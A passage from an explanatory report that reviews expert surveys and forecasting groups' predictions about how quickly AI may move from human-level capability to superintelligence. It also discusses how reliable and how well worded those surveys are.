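Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration may also be narrow. Better algorithms might speed up the search for even better ones, while progress stays slow in work that a computer can't easily check, such as medicine or management. But a narrow system could discover a more general way to learn, and its progress would then spread to other kinds of work.

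Companies could measure the return on capability much more directly than they do now. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic could randomly assign the newer model to some research teams and the older one to others, then compare how much they achieve. A difference of 15% would put the company at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list results from a randomised trial of this kind among the data they most want.

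## What experts and forecasters expect after human level

Until companies publish trials like this, most forecasts of what follows human-level AI will rest on judgement. An expert's date for human-level AI doesn't show what she expects afterwards. Whether she expects it next year or in 2060, she may think that superintelligence will follow within a month or that progress will stall for decades.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

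The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known early survey of experts, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that one that "greatly surpasses" every human in most professions would follow within 2 years and within 30 years.

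| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Within 2 years, if the chance is the same every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 14% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 9% |

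The last column is a calculation from the 30-year answers. If p is the chance within 30 years and every year is equally likely to bring the breakthrough, the chance within 2 years is

1 − (1 − p)^(2/30).

If the yearly chance of superintelligence were constant after human-level AI, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after 15 years for the whole sample, 9 for the AGI conferences and 30 for the most cited authors. Most groups' two-year answers are close to what a constant yearly chance would give. People who expected an intelligence explosion would have put most of the probability in the first few years, and the typical respondent did not. This reading is rough, because the two medians in each row may come from different people.

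The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had helped organise, supplied 42% of the answers and were by far the most confident. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To find out whether people who had not replied thought differently, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for answers, but only three responded. They compared only the dates those three gave for human-level AI, so the check did not test whether non-respondents had different views on superintelligence.

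Müller and Bostrom also cite a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The median estimates gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing as human in conversation by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The last two dates suggest that respondents expected AI to take only five years to get from ordinary conversation to the top of the human range. The poll did not cover anything beyond that.

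### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger samples of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The questions hardly changed between the first three rounds, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers from those rounds can be compared.

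The definition of human-level AI is much stricter in these surveys than in Müller and Bostrom's. Unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The follow-up question was about machines "vastly better" than people at all professions. In 2016 the median respondent gave such machines a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 50% chance within 30 years. In 2022 the median estimates were 10% and 60%.

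Respondents also estimated the chance that the pace of technological progress worldwide would rise dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimates in both years were 20% within two years and 80% within 30. Respondents therefore thought that technology would speed up even if no machine became vastly better than people.

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% of respondents to a 2023 AI Impacts survey considered an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. This slightly overstates the result. The survey asked how likely it was that a particular argument was broadly correct. The argument was that, once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A respondent could agree that this could happen and still think it probably wouldn't. The 53% also includes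 everyone who chose "about even chance", which covered 41 to 60%.

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before many of the developments that have since changed forecasters' minds. The most quoted results concern arrival dates and the risk of human extinction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, respondents gave a median of 2098. These questions describe nearly the same event, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also automate every occupation. The 56-year gap between the answers is longer than the 30-year period in the superintelligence question.

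### The AI Futures Project's dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
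| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario was published. The scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year.

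In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the forecast date for the automation of coding by three to five years. The model's representative dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The model accounted for shortages of power and chips and for delays in building data centres. The two dates are a little over three years apart, but the model's median interval may differ, because the simulation with the middle date for one milestone may not have the middle date for the other.

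AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether it would be finite. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double, so a speed-up of 2 times would be followed by 3, then 5, then 9.

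The latest forecasts are much more dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could still fall short of ASI, will arrive before 2028.

The largest reason for the change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the 80% share holds, AI could have made progress between 1.24 and 2.6 times as fast. The low end would mean that AI was giving researchers useful help, while the high end would be strong evidence of a feedback loop.

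The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little less than even odds. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small community whose premises are still hotly contested. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be, especially as many changed their minds after reading the same redacted report. Naam objects that, at 80% reliability, the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete in real work grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied.

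### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI (human-level AI) exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could match the median person at everything, and so count as AGI for Genewein and colleagues, long before it outperformed nine in ten lawyers and nine in ten architects at their own work. The panel's dates for AGI therefore include some of the progress that other forecasters would place after human level.

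But the definition can't explain the whole difference from the AI Futures Project. The project's forecasters think AI that can automate all white-collar work may well exist before 2028, and such AI would have to meet a broadly similar standard. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, but a gap of about twenty years probably reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

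### How far to trust the answers

Wording affects some answers much more than others. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four different ways, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Wording seems to affect answers about dates more, perhaps because respondents have to imagine a particular machine before they can estimate when it will exist.

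Even the answers to a carefully worded question can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first presented this as the experts' probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. An expert could answer 23% because she saw a 23% chance that everyone would agree progress had been rapid, or because she was sure that progress would be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid.

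Few of the people invited to these surveys reply. In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and 2,052 of them answered, about 10%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups had responded to the 2023 round at similar rates. One type of researcher is therefore less likely to have dominated the results, but within every group, people with strong opinions about AI could still have been more likely to reply. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about their field.

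Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. When the institute's panel began its 2026 survey, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months. The recent trend was closer to four months, which would have given more than six hours. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People closer to the work have also underestimated it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

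Mathematics is similar. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof holds up, the first group was much too cautious.

This record doesn't justify moving every forecast closer. Experts may have underestimated progress on tasks that a program can check and still be right about slower progress elsewhere. An error about when AI reaches human level also doesn't show whether their estimates of the time from there to superintelligence are too long or too short. That interval may be short if human-level AI arrives early because machines have begun to do the research, but it could be long if the cause is heavy spending on chips, which can't keep growing at the same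 rate.

No superintelligence has ever arrived, so forecasters can't check their predictions about one against past outcomes. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out every day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts she knows how often her "70%" comes true. Metaculus has questions on how many months will separate AGI from superintelligence, but none can be settled until both have arrived. Until then, the only evidence of its forecasters' skill is their record on other questions. The closest past cases are machines that overtook people at a single skill, such as chess, and none of those machines could take over the research that produced its successor.

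*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. When experts are this divided, their median forecast can be a number that few of them believe.

### What nobody has asked

Respondents to these surveys estimated when, or with what probability, AI will pass a threshold. None of the surveys included a question about how high the limit lies. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, an AI that greatly surpasses every person would count as superintelligence whether it then stopped improving or went on improving for a thousand years.

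The news site Cybernews came closest to asking about the limit when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would. Some respondents therefore seem to think that present methods could reach human level but not go far beyond it. The sample was small, though, and 5.9% of those who answered thought superintelligence already existed, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

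A proper survey could ask about the limit directly, using the question Davidson and Houlden asked informally about how far software could exceed the brain's efficiency. Efficiency relative to the brain at least has a unit, so experts who answered "a thousandfold" and "a trillionfold" would know what they disagreed about.
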